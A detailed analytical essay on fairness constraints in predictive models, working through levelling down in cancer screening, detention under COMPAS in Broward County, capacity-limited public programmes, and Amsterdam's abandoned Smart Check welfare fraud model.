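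Most egalitarians are pluralists, who value people's welfare as well as equality. A pluralist can say that the levelled-down cancer model is better in one respect, since it treats the groups alike, but worse overall, since more people die. Christiano and Braynen argue that by the principle of equality itself, properly understood, an equal state is better when people in it are better off. On either view, the developer should not lower white patients' recall. Some researchers in fair machine learning defend strict equality of errors. Mittelstadt and colleagues quote Kuppler and colleagues, who see no obvious reason why some people should face a higher chance of a wrong prediction than others. That is an argument against the gap, but it doesn't justify closing it by adding errors for one group.

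The stronger defence of levelling down is that equality has good effects. Inequality can breed stigma, servility and arrogance, and make it harder for people to live together as equals. Taking something away from an advantaged group can also put pressure on an institution. When opponents sued to stop same-sex couples marrying in Benton County, Oregon, the county suspended all marriage licences until the courts settled the question. Gay and lesbian residents understood this as a step towards equal treatment.

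Levelling down can also send the opposite message. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them. Black and white residents then had the same access to a pool, but the city had shown that it would rather close the pools than integrate them. The US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971.

Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that a developer might deliberately worsen a model for the largest group of customers, so that nobody would buy it until it worked for everyone. This could be justified only as a temporary measure with a stated aim. A fairness toolkit lowers recall without such an aim. *Does the End Justify the Means?* (Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy, 2022), which is about the moral justification of fairness methods, is among the works Mittelstadt and colleagues cite for the observation that group fairness measures tend to level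 down.

A developer who wants to apply pressure could also withhold the model, which at least avoids giving patients deliberately worse readings. But as Abdulrahman and Trengove (2025) note in *Levelling up as a fair solution in AI enabled cancer screening*, patients for whom the model works well then lose its benefits. A middle course is to use the best model available while collecting more data on the patients it serves badly. Zhang and colleagues give a practical reason to start with the model that works best for the worst-off group. It can always be made equal later by worsening it for the other groups, but turning an equal model into the best one for the worst-off group is much harder.

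Abdulrahman and Trengove describe a case from bowel-cancer screening that doesn't involve AI. The test measures blood in a stool sample, and at any threshold it finds a smaller share of cancers in women than in men. England refers both sexes for further investigation, usually a colonoscopy, at 120 micrograms of blood per gram. Sweden refers men at 80 and women at 40. The Swedish rule has made detection more equal, but more women have a colonoscopy that finds nothing. Raising the men's threshold instead would also narrow the gap, with fewer colonoscopies, but Abdulrahman and Trengove reject this as unethical because it would miss more cancers in men.

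They recommend a lower threshold for a group when an analysis by group has shown that the test misses more cases in that group, the follow-up carries little risk, and a clinician checks the result before anything is done to the patient. This is harder to do for race than for sex. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that people describe their own race differently over time, that a hospital would need a separate threshold for every combination of traits, and that small groups have too few cases to set one accurately.

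The levelling-down objection is strongest when diagnosing one patient correctly takes nothing from another. For example, reading a white patient's scan accurately doesn't use up anything a Black patient needs. But if a clinic has no spare colonoscopy appointments, raising the men's threshold while lowering the women's would give women appointments that men would otherwise have had.

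## Pretrial detention and public programmes with a fixed number of places

Many public bodies have limited capacity, like a clinic with no spare colonoscopy appointments. A housing inspectorate can staff only so many visits, and a school programme can fund only so many pupils. When capacity is fixed, a fairness constraint can change which people the model flags but not how many.

### What a fixed number does to the measures

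When a model can flag fewer people, the drop in false alarms offsets the extra missed cases, but this can't happen if the number of places is fixed. For each additional true case the model misses, a place goes to someone who is not a case. That adds both a missed case and a false alarm, so recall, precision and accuracy all fall.

Suppose the model finds x fewer true cases. Then

fall in recall = x ÷ number of true cases

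fall in precision = x ÷ number of places

fall in accuracy = 2x ÷ number of people

Dividing the first line by the third gives

fall in recall = fall in accuracy ÷ (2 × base rate)

In a hypothetical population of 10,000 people, 200 are true cases, and a programme has 500 places. A fairness constraint reduces the number of true cases the programme finds from 100 to 80.

| | Original model | Constrained model |
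|---|---|---|
| True cases found | 100 | 80 |
| False positives | 400 | 420 |
| True cases missed | 100 | 120 |
| Recall | 50% | 40% |
| Precision | 20% | 16% |
| Accuracy | 95.0% | 94.6% |

Because the base rate is 2%, recall falls 25 times as far as accuracy. At a base rate of 50%, the two would fall equally, and at higher rates accuracy would fall further.

*Resource-constrained Fairness* tests this on real data. Its experiments imposed equal selection rates across groups while keeping the number of people selected fixed, and averaged the losses over every overall selection rate from 1% to 100%. The ratios in the last two columns are calculated from its published figures.

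| Dataset | Base rate | Loss of recall | Loss of accuracy | Recall loss ÷ accuracy loss | 1 ÷ (2 × base rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (wearing earrings) | 20.7% | 6.2 points | 2.6 points | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Adult (high income) | 23.9% | 2.3 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Dutch census (prestigious job) | 47.6% | 2.8 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| COMPAS (low risk) | 52.1% | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Law school (passing the bar) | 89.0% | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

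The formula holds to within rounding. All five base rates are far above those of a typical cancer screen or fraud check, so tests on these datasets give little idea of how far recall and accuracy can diverge.

When the number of places is fixed, maximising accuracy also maximises recall. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (Bachmat and Livni Navon, 2026) proves this for any relative weighting of missed cases and false alarms. The earlier problem, in which a method maximised accuracy by flagging fewer people, therefore cannot arise. Accuracy ranks the options correctly but still understates the differences between them when cases are rare.

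The loss from each swap also changes. Moving a place from someone who scores p to someone who scores q loses p − q true cases on average, however far either score is from one half. Suppose that in the example the constraint moves 200 places. The people who lose them have scores spread evenly between 0.10 and 0.20, so 30 of them are true cases. The people who gain them have scores spread evenly between 0 and 0.10, so 10 are true cases. The net loss is 20 true cases, although the outcome changes for 40.

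If the constraint had moved only the 100 places nearest the cut-off, the programme would have lost 12.5 cases and gained 7.5, a net loss of five. Halving the number of swaps cuts the loss to a quarter. In the screening service that could change how many people it flagged, halving the adjustment only halved the loss of recall. When the number of places is fixed, a mild constraint should therefore reduce recall only slightly, but the loss grows quickly once the constraint reaches people far from the cut-off.

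When the number of places is fixed, a minimum rate constraint no longer prevents the better-off group's recall from falling. Mittelstadt and Russell, who had proposed that rule, show with two co-authors in *Resource-constrained Fairness* that raising the worst-off group's recall as far as possible ends in equal recall, because any group above the minimum has places that could go to the group below. They regard taking places from the better-off group as necessary here, and use the term "levelling down" only for leaving places empty.

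### Detaining 30% of defendants in Broward County

The best-known estimate of how much a fairness constraint worsens results when the number of places is fixed comes from Broward County, Florida, where courts use COMPAS scores in setting bail. For *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested there in 2013 and 2014 and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants high risk, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, replied that similar shares of the Black and white defendants labelled high risk went on to reoffend. Both findings can be true because the two groups reoffended at different rates overall.

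Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, estimated how much violent crime would result from closing such gaps without detaining more people. They used 3,377 Black and white defendants from the same data and counted a defendant as a true case if police arrested them for a violent crime within two years. They trained their own model on every available feature except race, and it ranked defendants slightly better than COMPAS (AUC 0.75 against 0.73).

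Each rule in the comparison detains 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS scored as medium or high risk. The rule that prevents the most violent crime applies one risk threshold to everyone. It detains 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants who would not commit a violent crime, it detains 32% of those who are Black and 14% of those who are white.

They then imposed three constraints, one at a time, and chose the thresholds that satisfied it and prevented the most crime. The first required equal detention rates. The second required equal false-positive rates, the measure on which Angwin and colleagues had criticised COMPAS. The third required equal detention rates only among defendants with similar numbers of prior convictions, grouped as none, one or two, three or four, and five or more. The estimates are averages over 100 random splits of the data.

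| Constraint | Detained people who are low risk | Low-risk people detained per 1,000 defendants | Rise in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 51 | 9% |
| Equal false-positive rates | 14% | 42 | 7% |
| Equal detention rates at similar numbers of convictions | 10% | 30 | 4% |

"Low risk" here means that the single-threshold rule would have released the person. Because the number detained stays the same, each low-risk person detained takes the place of a higher-risk defendant, who is released. Under equal detention rates, the share of white defendants in jail rises from 18% to 30%, and the share of Black defendants falls from 40% to 30%. This harms the victims of the additional crimes and the lower-risk white defendants jailed before trial.

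Corbett-Davies and colleagues don't report recall, but the following hypothetical example fits their detention and false-positive rates. Suppose 170 of 1,000 defendants would commit a violent crime if released, and the single-threshold rule detains 105 of them. It misses 65, and a 9% rise in that number adds about six. Recall then falls from 62% to 58%, precision from 35% to 33%, and accuracy from 74.0% to 72.8%. The 51 people released are about 12 percentage points more likely to commit a violent crime than the 51 detained instead. Other base rates would also fit, so these figures show only the rough scale.

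The share of defendants a county detains is a policy choice, unlike the number of beds in a full hospital. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that fixing this share is equivalent to setting how much crime a detention must prevent to be justified. A county that detains fewer people has in effect set that requirement higher. They suggest that, instead of using race-specific thresholds, a county could raise the threshold for everyone, which would mean fewer people wrongly detained in every group. It could also collect better data or supervise risky defendants in the community. They add that US courts would probably apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test, to a rule that released a Black defendant and detained an equally risky white one.

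### Arrest is a stand-in for crime

These estimates depend on arrest records, which measure crime imperfectly. If police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, they will arrest more Black people for the same conduct, and a model trained on arrests will underestimate the risk that white defendants pose. Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept this but think the problem is smaller for violent crime. They cite research in which the racial make-up of people arrested for violent offences matched what victims reported and what offenders said about themselves.

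Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, dispute this. They cite figures showing that Black people account for 29% of drug arrests but about 12.5% of illegal drug users, and federal data showing that Black people are arrested for violent crime at a much higher rate than white people but convicted at a lower rate. If arrests overstate the risk that Black defendants pose, some people released under a constraint are less dangerous than the data suggest, and the true rise in crime is smaller than 9%.

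This is a good reason to doubt the size of the estimate. Their experiment is weaker evidence that the loss disappears, because they did not hold the number of flagged people fixed. They used Fairlearn to constrain a model and tested it on 1,244 defendants, of whom 441 reoffended according to the follow-up data. The table treats reoffending as the positive class, whereas the paper treats low risk as the positive class.

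| | People flagged as high risk | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, first experiment | 300 | 48% | 74.2% |
| Equal selection rates | 23 | 5% | 65.9% |
| Original model, second experiment | 431 | 66% | 76.5% |
| Equal error rates | 219 | 41% | 75.9% |

The first constraint closed the racial gap by flagging almost nobody. The second halved the number flagged and lowered recall by 25 points but accuracy by only 0.6 points. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai see these releases as a correction for biased arrests. They may be partly right, but their data cannot distinguish people whom police arrested unfairly from people who committed a crime. The results also do not show what would happen if a court had to detain the same number of people.

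The Broward files also contain an error. Barenstein (2019) found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that ProPublica had applied a cut-off date to everyone except reoffenders in the two-year files, which raised the general reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. By the formula for a fixed number of places, recall falls 1.4 times as far as accuracy at the correct rate and 1.1 times as far at the inflated rate, so the error makes the two falls look closer in size than they are.

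### Four programmes that equalised recall

By contrast, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, equalised recall in four programmes where a place is a benefit and found almost no loss of precision. They had built models with public agencies for three of the programmes. The fourth was a hypothetical service for DonorsChoose, an American website where teachers raise money for classroom projects, which they used because its data were public.

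| Programme | What the model predicts | Records | Places | Base rate | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | Return to jail within a year | 61,192 people | 500 | 12% | Race |
| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | A violation within a year | 4,593 properties | 500 | 43% | Neighbourhood income |
| Support for pupils, El Salvador | Not returning to school next year | 801,242 pupils | 10,000 | 25% | Age for school grade |
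| Help with classroom fundraising, US | Missing the funding goal within four months | 210,310 projects | 1,000 | 24% | School poverty |

The records cover several years, and each programme fills its places from a smaller group at any one time. In El Salvador, for example, the programme chooses from about 300,000 pupils a year.

For each programme, Rodolfa and colleagues chose the model with the highest precision among the people given places. They then set a separate threshold for each group so that recall matched and the total number of places stayed the same. To imitate real use, they set the thresholds on one period's data and measured the results on a later one. They repeated this over five to ten periods in each programme.

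Before the adjustment, the Johnson County models had about 50% higher recall for white people than for everyone else. In El Salvador the disparity was as large as 250%. The adjustment reduced these gaps substantially, and precision changed by less than one percentage point in every programme. None of the changes was statistically significant, though with so few periods the tests could have missed a small loss. The one-point limit is more informative than the tests, because it amounts to fewer than five people among Johnson County's 500, or fewer than 100 pupils among El Salvador's 10,000.

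The results were less reliable for small groups. Hispanic people made up about 11% of the Johnson County data, and the gap in recall between them and white people varied more from period to period. Rodolfa and colleagues also tried picking the best model for each group separately. This did worse at equalising recall for Hispanic people, probably because a model can look good by chance when there are few people to judge it on.

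Another method adds the fairness constraint during training. In a test that selected the 500 highest scorers from the constrained model, recall was no more equal across groups than with an ordinary model. The constraint had balanced the groups at the model's own threshold, but the balance did not hold at the different threshold needed to fill 500 places. An agency with a fixed number of places therefore has to equalise recall at the threshold that fills them.

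### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

The studies' results differ partly because they imposed different constraints. Corbett-Davies and colleagues tested equal detention rates and equal false-positive rates, but not equal recall, the only rule that Rodolfa and colleagues used. Equal recall allows a group with more true cases to have more places, so it usually requires fewer swaps. *Resource-constrained Fairness* compared equal recall with equal selection rates on Broward data, with "low risk" as the positive outcome and the number selected held fixed. Precision fell by an average of 2.6 points under equal selection rates and 1.4 under equal recall. On the CelebA photographs, it fell by 6.9 and 0.9 points respectively.

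The losses are also reported in different units. In the illustration with 1,000 defendants, a 9% rise in violent crime corresponds to a fall in precision of about two points, so it is closer to a one-point fall than it sounds. In El Salvador, around 75,000 of the 300,000 pupils would drop out, and a model with 50% precision would reach 5,000 of them. If precision fell by one point, the programme would miss 100 more, a rise of about 0.14% in the number missed. Recall would fall from 6.7% to 6.5%. No constraint could greatly increase the number missed, because the programme reaches so few of the pupils who would drop out.

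The fall in precision equals the share of places reassigned multiplied by the difference in score between the people who lose them and the people who gain them. If 15% of places are reassigned and the scores differ by five percentage points, precision falls by 0.75 points. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the difference was small in their programmes because true cases were common both just above and just below a high cut-off. Their four models also had a precision of roughly two to five times the base rate, so even the people just below the cut-off were often true cases. In Broward, by contrast, a rule that detains 30% of defendants includes people well down the ranking, and the difference in the illustration was about 12 points.

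Rodolfa and colleagues hypothesise that scarce places keep the loss from a fairness constraint small, and later evidence supports only part of this. If it were always true, the loss would be smallest at the lowest selection rates. *Resource-constrained Fairness* found the opposite for precision in four of six datasets, including Adult and COMPAS. It agrees that the loss can be negligible when places are very scarce, but only if true cases greatly outnumber the places and the model is good enough. El Salvador, with more than seven potential dropouts for every place, fits that description.

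When a programme has few places, each true case lost is a large share of the places but a small share of all true cases, so precision can drop sharply while recall cannot. Recall can fall by at most the number of places divided by the number of true cases, which is 13 points in El Salvador. A programme with places for nearly everyone also loses little recall, because most true cases get a place under any rule.

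*Resource-constrained Fairness* also varied the Adult data to test what else affects the performance lost to the fairness constraint. The loss grew with the difference in base rates and with the size of the disadvantaged group, because more places then had to move between groups. Adding noise to everyone's data reduced the loss, since a worse model's performance has less room to fall. Adding noise only to the disadvantaged group's data increased the loss, much faster under equal recall than under equal selection rates.

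### When the model knows little about one group

Equal recall can therefore be the rule that misses more true cases. Suppose 10,000 people fall into two groups of 5,000, each with 100 true cases, and there are 100 places. In group A, the model can pick out 100 people of whom 80 are true cases. In group B, it has no useful information, so it gives everyone a score of 0.02.

| Rule | Places for A | Places for B | True cases found | Recall | Accuracy |
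|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 100 | 0 | 80 | 40% | 98.6% |
| Equal selection rates | 50 | 50 | 41 | 20.5% | 97.8% |
| Equal recall | 2 | 98 | 4 | 2% | 97.1% |

To match group A's recall, the programme has to choose people in group B almost at random, and it needs about 40 places in B for every place in A. It then finds one-twentieth of the cases it found before, while accuracy falls by only 1.5 percentage points.

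Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that, under equal recall, the ratio of cases found without the constraint to cases found with it has no upper limit. They propose a variant that counts only the true cases a programme could reach by giving a group every place, which in the example is 80 in A and two in B. The programme must then find the same share of each count, which happens when both groups get 50 places. They prove that the ratio is bounded under this variant. They also adapt proportional fairness, a rule from economics that maximises the product of the groups' benefits, and show that the ratio is bounded under that rule too. In the example, it also gives each group 50 places.

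An awkward consequence of the variant is that a group can claim less when the model has less information about it, because fewer of its cases count as reachable. An agency that had neglected to collect good data on B would therefore owe B less than under ordinary equal recall. In the example, only one of the 50 places given to B goes to a true case, and better data on B would help far more than either rule.

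### One threshold and a hard limit

Rodolfa and colleagues' remedy requires group-specific thresholds, which may be unlawful. Section 106 of the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from using different cut-off scores by race or sex. Johnson County's outreach is a government programme, so race-specific thresholds there could face the strict scrutiny that Corbett-Davies and colleagues expect for detention. Thresholds based on a neighbourhood's income or a pupil's age for their grade would not classify anyone by race.

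Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, tested a method that uses one threshold for everyone. It picks the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of missed cases, false alarms and the gap in recall between groups. If that threshold would flag more people than there are places, the method uses the lowest threshold that fits. In more than 80% of the settings they tried, the limit on places determined the threshold, so the weight given to fairness made no difference.

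The method uses one threshold and a fixed score for each person, so the programme always selects the same people when every place is filled. A fairness weight can change the result only by raising the threshold and leaving places empty. To give the places to different people, an agency restricted to a single threshold would have to change the scores, as with the group-blind lender, and could face the same problem of masked candidates.

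With places for 25% of people, the method's recall ranged from 41% to 70%. With more places, the method could use a lower threshold and find more cases, and an agency with more money could add places for the disadvantaged group without taking any from the others. *Resource-constrained Fairness* gives the maximum number of extra places that equal selection rates could require. If the disadvantaged group is a fifth of 10,000 people and there are 500 places, in the worst case all 500 go to the other 8,000 people, a rate of 6.25%. Matching that rate for the remaining 2,000 takes 125 more places. No similar guarantee exists for equal recall, because if a model ranks a group badly enough, an agency might have to select everyone in the group to find the true cases.

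## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

Unlike a place in the four programmes that equalised recall, a welfare fraud check is a burden, so fairness rules for it usually aim to protect people flagged by mistake. Amsterdam built such a rule into Smart Check, a model that screened welfare applications, and dropped it in 2023 after a trial on real applicants. Most of the public evidence about the model's errors comes from *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom to which the city gave the model's code. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the newsroom's tests itself and returned totals.

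### What the city built

The city began designing Smart Check in 2019. That year a scandal broke over the national childcare benefits system. The authorities had used an algorithm to draw up risk profiles and had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

In Amsterdam's existing process, a caseworker reviews every application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes a joint investigation by Lighthouse, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's initial review, so that the city would investigate fewer people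 and find errors in a larger share of their applications.

The model used 15 features, including past benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. It was group-blind: it left out gender, nationality and age, and the city also tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. It scored each application and flagged those above 0.56. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, lists three human steps after a flag: one employee checked whether the application deserved an investigation, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision.

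The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Over half of the training examples were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the real population. The label means that staff judged an application to deserve further investigation, not that anyone committed fraud, and the city admitted that staff applied it subjectively. In this section, a true case is an application with that label, and a blameless applicant is someone whose application does not have it.

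### The measure the city chose

Amsterdam decided to equalise the number of wrongly flagged people as a share of everyone in each group, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The city also considered equal precision, but objected that precision measures the model's efficiency and captures little of its overall effect on vulnerable groups.

An agency can calculate the chosen measure, unlike recall or the false-positive rate, by checking only the people it flags. But the measure leaves out missed cases, which matter to some applicants as well as to taxpayers, because people who receive money they are not entitled to may have to repay it. The city projected that the model would keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection and save €2.4 million.

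The share of a group's members who are wrongly flagged also understates the risk to blameless people, because it equals the group's false-positive rate times its share of blameless people. If a group has many true cases, fewer of its members are blameless, so each blameless person can face a high risk of being flagged while the share wrongly flagged stays modest.

Lighthouse published four rates for the original model, split by whether applicants had Dutch nationality. It did not publish recall or accuracy, but both can be calculated from the four rates. The first four rows of the table are the published rates, and the rest are derived from them.

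| | How to get it | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | published | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, share of whole group | published | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False-positive rate | published | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Precision | 100% − published share of flags that were wrong | 66.7% | 60.4% |
| Correctly flagged, share of whole group | selection rate − wrongly flagged | 35.4% | 20.9% |
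| Blameless, share of whole group | wrongly flagged ÷ false-positive rate | 40.3% | 53.0% |
| Base rate | 100% − blameless | 59.7% | 47.0% |
| Recall | correctly flagged ÷ base rate | 59.2% | 44.4% |
| Missed, share of whole group | base rate − correctly flagged | 24.3% | 26.1% |
| Accuracy | 100% − wrongly flagged − missed | 58.0% | 60.2% |

Accuracy differs by only two percentage points between the groups, but recall differs by 15 and the false-positive rate by 18. The model found a larger share of the true cases among non-Dutch applicants, but also flagged a much larger share of the blameless ones. These differences nearly cancel out in the accuracy figure. Non-Dutch applicants fared 29% worse on the city's measure, but a blameless non-Dutch applicant was 70% more likely to be flagged than a blameless Dutch one.

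The accuracy itself is poor. Flagging every non-Dutch applicant would have been right 59.7% of the time, slightly more often than the model was.

The near-equality in accuracy also depends on the share of true cases in the data. The derived base rates, 60% and 47%, resemble those in the training data, not those in the real population. If 7% of each group were true cases and the model kept the same recall and false-positive rates, its accuracy would be 56% for non-Dutch applicants and 72% for Dutch ones, a 16-point gap that comparing accuracy on the original data would miss.

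### Reweighting the training data

The city then reweighted its training data, a method the fairness toolkits also offer. Among applicants labelled investigation worthy, it gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one. It did the reverse among the other applicants. It did not try to correct any other difference between groups.

Suppose a model could use nationality and there were equal numbers of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, with the base rates above. The standard weights would in effect raise the 0.56 threshold to about 0.62 for non-Dutch applicants and lower it to about 0.50 for Dutch ones. Smart Check could not use nationality, so the weights could affect scores only through its 15 features. They would lower the scores of anyone whose features were typical of non-Western applicants, whatever their own nationality.

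The method worked on the city's measure. The model had been almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and afterwards the two rates were nearly equal. But Lighthouse found that the method substantially widened the gap in precision, which was already higher for flags on non-Dutch applicants than for flags on Dutch ones. The original model had also wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that gap widened too. The city had not checked for a bias against parents because its analysis did not consider whether applicants had children.

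The parents' result probably comes from the features. If some of the 15 were correlated with both nationality and family life, adjusting their influence to help one group would also change parents' scores. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had similarly warned that reweighting might reduce bias against migrants overall but still leave the model unfair to, for example, migrant women.

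Lighthouse's written analysis does not give recall for either version of the model, so calculating the change would require the confusion matrices it published as data. The direction of the change is fairly predictable, since reweighting lowers scores in the group with more labelled cases. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) measured this with six kinds of classifier. Reweighting raised the share of missed cases by 3.9 to 6.2 points in groups with higher base rates and lowered it in groups with lower ones, by as much as 11.2 points in a minority group. Recall fell most in small groups with high base rates and in groups with many true cases close to the threshold. A fall of 3.9 to 6.2 points in Amsterdam would have taken recall for non-Dutch applicants from 59% to between 53% and 55%.

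There is some doubt about the figures. When the city reran parts of its analysis for Lighthouse, it could not reproduce its own split between training and test data. The results for the reweighted model also differed from those in the city's bias report by more than rounding would explain, although they were in the same direction.

### Why closing one gap opened another

Two groups with different base rates cannot have the same precision, recall and false-positive rate unless the model is perfect. For each group,

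wrong flags ÷ right flags = (false-positive rate ÷ recall) × (blameless people ÷ true cases)

If recall and the false-positive rate match across the two groups, the first bracket is the same for both, but the second still differs, so precision must differ too.

The next table applies this to Amsterdam's original model, assuming 1,000 applicants in each group. The middle and last columns are hypothetical. In both, the city flags as many people and finds as many true cases as before, but some flags move from non-Dutch to Dutch applicants. The middle column moves 45 flags, and both the people who lose a flag and those who gain one have a 56% chance of being true cases. The last column moves 80 flags.

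| Non-Dutch / Dutch | Original model | City's measure equal | Equal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged, share of whole group | 17.7% / 13.7% | 15.7% / 15.7% | 13.6% / 17.8% |
| False-positive rate | 43.9% / 25.9% | 38.9% / 29.6% | 33.6% / 33.6% |
| Recall | 59.2% / 44.4% | 55.0% / 49.8% | 52.7% / 52.7% |
| Precision | 66.7% / 60.4% | 67.7% / 59.9% | 69.9% / 58.2% |
| Accuracy, everyone | 59.1% | 59.1% | 59.1% |
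| Recall, everyone | 52.7% | 52.7% | 52.7% |

Overall accuracy and recall are identical in all three columns, so a report giving only those figures would show no change. The precision gap, however, grows from 6.3 percentage points to 7.8 and then 11.7. When the model meets the city's measure, a blameless non-Dutch applicant is also nine points more likely to be flagged than a blameless Dutch one. If the city had equalised error rates instead, its own measure would have shown a bias against Dutch applicants.

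*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* gives the exact terms of this exchange. For a model that gives yes-or-no answers, it sorts the gaps between two groups into two kinds. Gaps in error rates are the differences in recall and in the false-positive rate. Gaps in meaning are the differences in what a decision implies about a person, namely precision and the share of unflagged people who are true cases. Each gap gets a weight, which is larger where both groups are well represented. Then

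weighted gaps in meaning + weighted gaps in error rates = squared error × (group's share of true cases − group's share of everyone else)

The squared error calculation replaces each decision with the share of true cases among the people who received it. In Amsterdam's original model, that share is 64% for flagged people and 45% for the rest. Subtracting the share from each person's true outcome (one for a true case, zero for anyone else), squaring the differences and averaging them gives 0.240. With equal-sized groups, non-Dutch applicants are 55.9% of the true cases and 43.2% of everyone else, a difference of 0.127. Multiplying this difference by the squared error gives 0.031.

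All three columns have the same total because the overall numbers of right and wrong decisions do not change. Gaps in error rates make up about 25% of that total in the original model, 11% when the city's measure is equal, and none when error rates are equal. In that last case, gaps in meaning account for the whole total.

Total unfairness can shrink only if the model improves or the groups become more alike. Smart Check had a lot of room to improve. Its squared error was 0.240, and giving every applicant the same 53% chance of being a true case would have produced an error of 0.249. The 15 features therefore provided little information about who deserved an investigation, and most of the unfairness that an uninformative model would have had to distribute remained.

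Lighthouse describes the conflict as mathematically guaranteed and compares it to a game of whack-a-mole. This is true of a model whose information stays the same, but a better model can narrow several gaps at once. Not every other measure gets worse. In the hypothetical columns, for example, the gap in selection rates narrows from 18 points to nine and then to two.

The identity is also a limited guide to harm because it adds signed gaps. A gap that favours one group can cancel one that favours the other, so a small total does not prove that each gap is small. In one of the paper's experiments, increasing the penalty on the score gap among true cases also narrowed the gap among non-cases on some datasets, but on the COMPAS data it reversed that gap.

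### The pilot

In the city's internal tests, the model had been 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city wrote in its register entry for the pilot that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it was better than staff at identifying applications worth investigating. The pilot ran from April to July 2023 according to the register, or from June to August according to Lighthouse. The city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model, and this time a flag could have real consequences for the applicant.

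In the pilot, the reweighted model flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer, and it was hardly better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The original model had wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones, and men 14% more often than women. The reweighted model had the opposite biases, wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones and women 22% more often than men.

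Rutger Groot Wassink, who oversaw the city's social affairs, told the council in late November 2023 that he had stopped the pilot. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to the autumn of 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

Amsterdam then went back to relying on its caseworkers. The city had also tested them for bias, which few agencies do before they introduce a model, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that going back to them was also a biased choice. The model in the pilot was biased in the same direction as the caseworkers it was meant to improve on.

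### Reweighting, the threshold and the new applicants

Between the original tests and the pilot, the city changed the model's weights and applied it to a different population, and the threshold of 0.56 no longer had the same meaning as in training. Each change could have affected the results, and the evidence only partly separates their effects.

The extra investigations came mostly from the threshold. About half the examples in the training data were true cases, so a score of 0.56 meant roughly a 56% chance of being one. If only 7% of real applicants are true cases, and they otherwise resemble the true cases in the training data, the same score means a chance of about 9%. The odds at a score of 0.56 are 0.56 ÷ 0.44 = 1.27, and the lower share of true cases multiplies them by 0.07 ÷ 0.93 = 0.075, giving odds of 0.096. To flag only people with at least a 56% chance, the city would have needed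 a threshold of about 0.94.

The original model's error rates show how many extra flags this could produce. Among 1,000 Dutch applicants of whom 70 are true cases, a recall of 44% and a false-positive rate of 26% give 31 right flags and 241 wrong ones. For 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, the figures are 41 right and 408 wrong. The reweighted model's rates were probably somewhat different, but it had the same problem, as the original model would have had without any fairness adjustment. Lighthouse noticed that false positives greatly outnumbered missed cases in the pilot and reached the same conclusion about the threshold.

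Lighthouse adds that the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold. That would have reduced the number of investigations, but it would also have found fewer true cases. At 0.56, the original model already missed 41% of true cases among non-Dutch applicants and 56% among Dutch applicants. A new threshold could also have upset the balance of wrong flags between groups, which the city had equalised at 0.56. The test of the Johnson County outreach programme showed that a balance that holds at one threshold can fail at another.

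The reversed bias is harder to explain, because a lower base rate alone would not have produced it. In the middle column of the table, the city's measure is equal for both groups at 15.7%. Applying that column's false-positive rates to a population in which 7% of each group are true cases makes the share of wrongly flagged people 36% for non-Dutch applicants and 28% for Dutch ones. The bias against non-Dutch applicants would therefore have returned, but the pilot showed the opposite.

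Reweighting may have overcorrected. Caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate, so non-Dutch people in the training data may have differed from ordinary non-Dutch applicants in ways that made them look riskier. Weights that balanced the groups in those data would then make ordinary non-Dutch applicants' scores too low. This would explain the nationality result, but it would not so easily explain the gender result, because the city had not tried to correct for gender.

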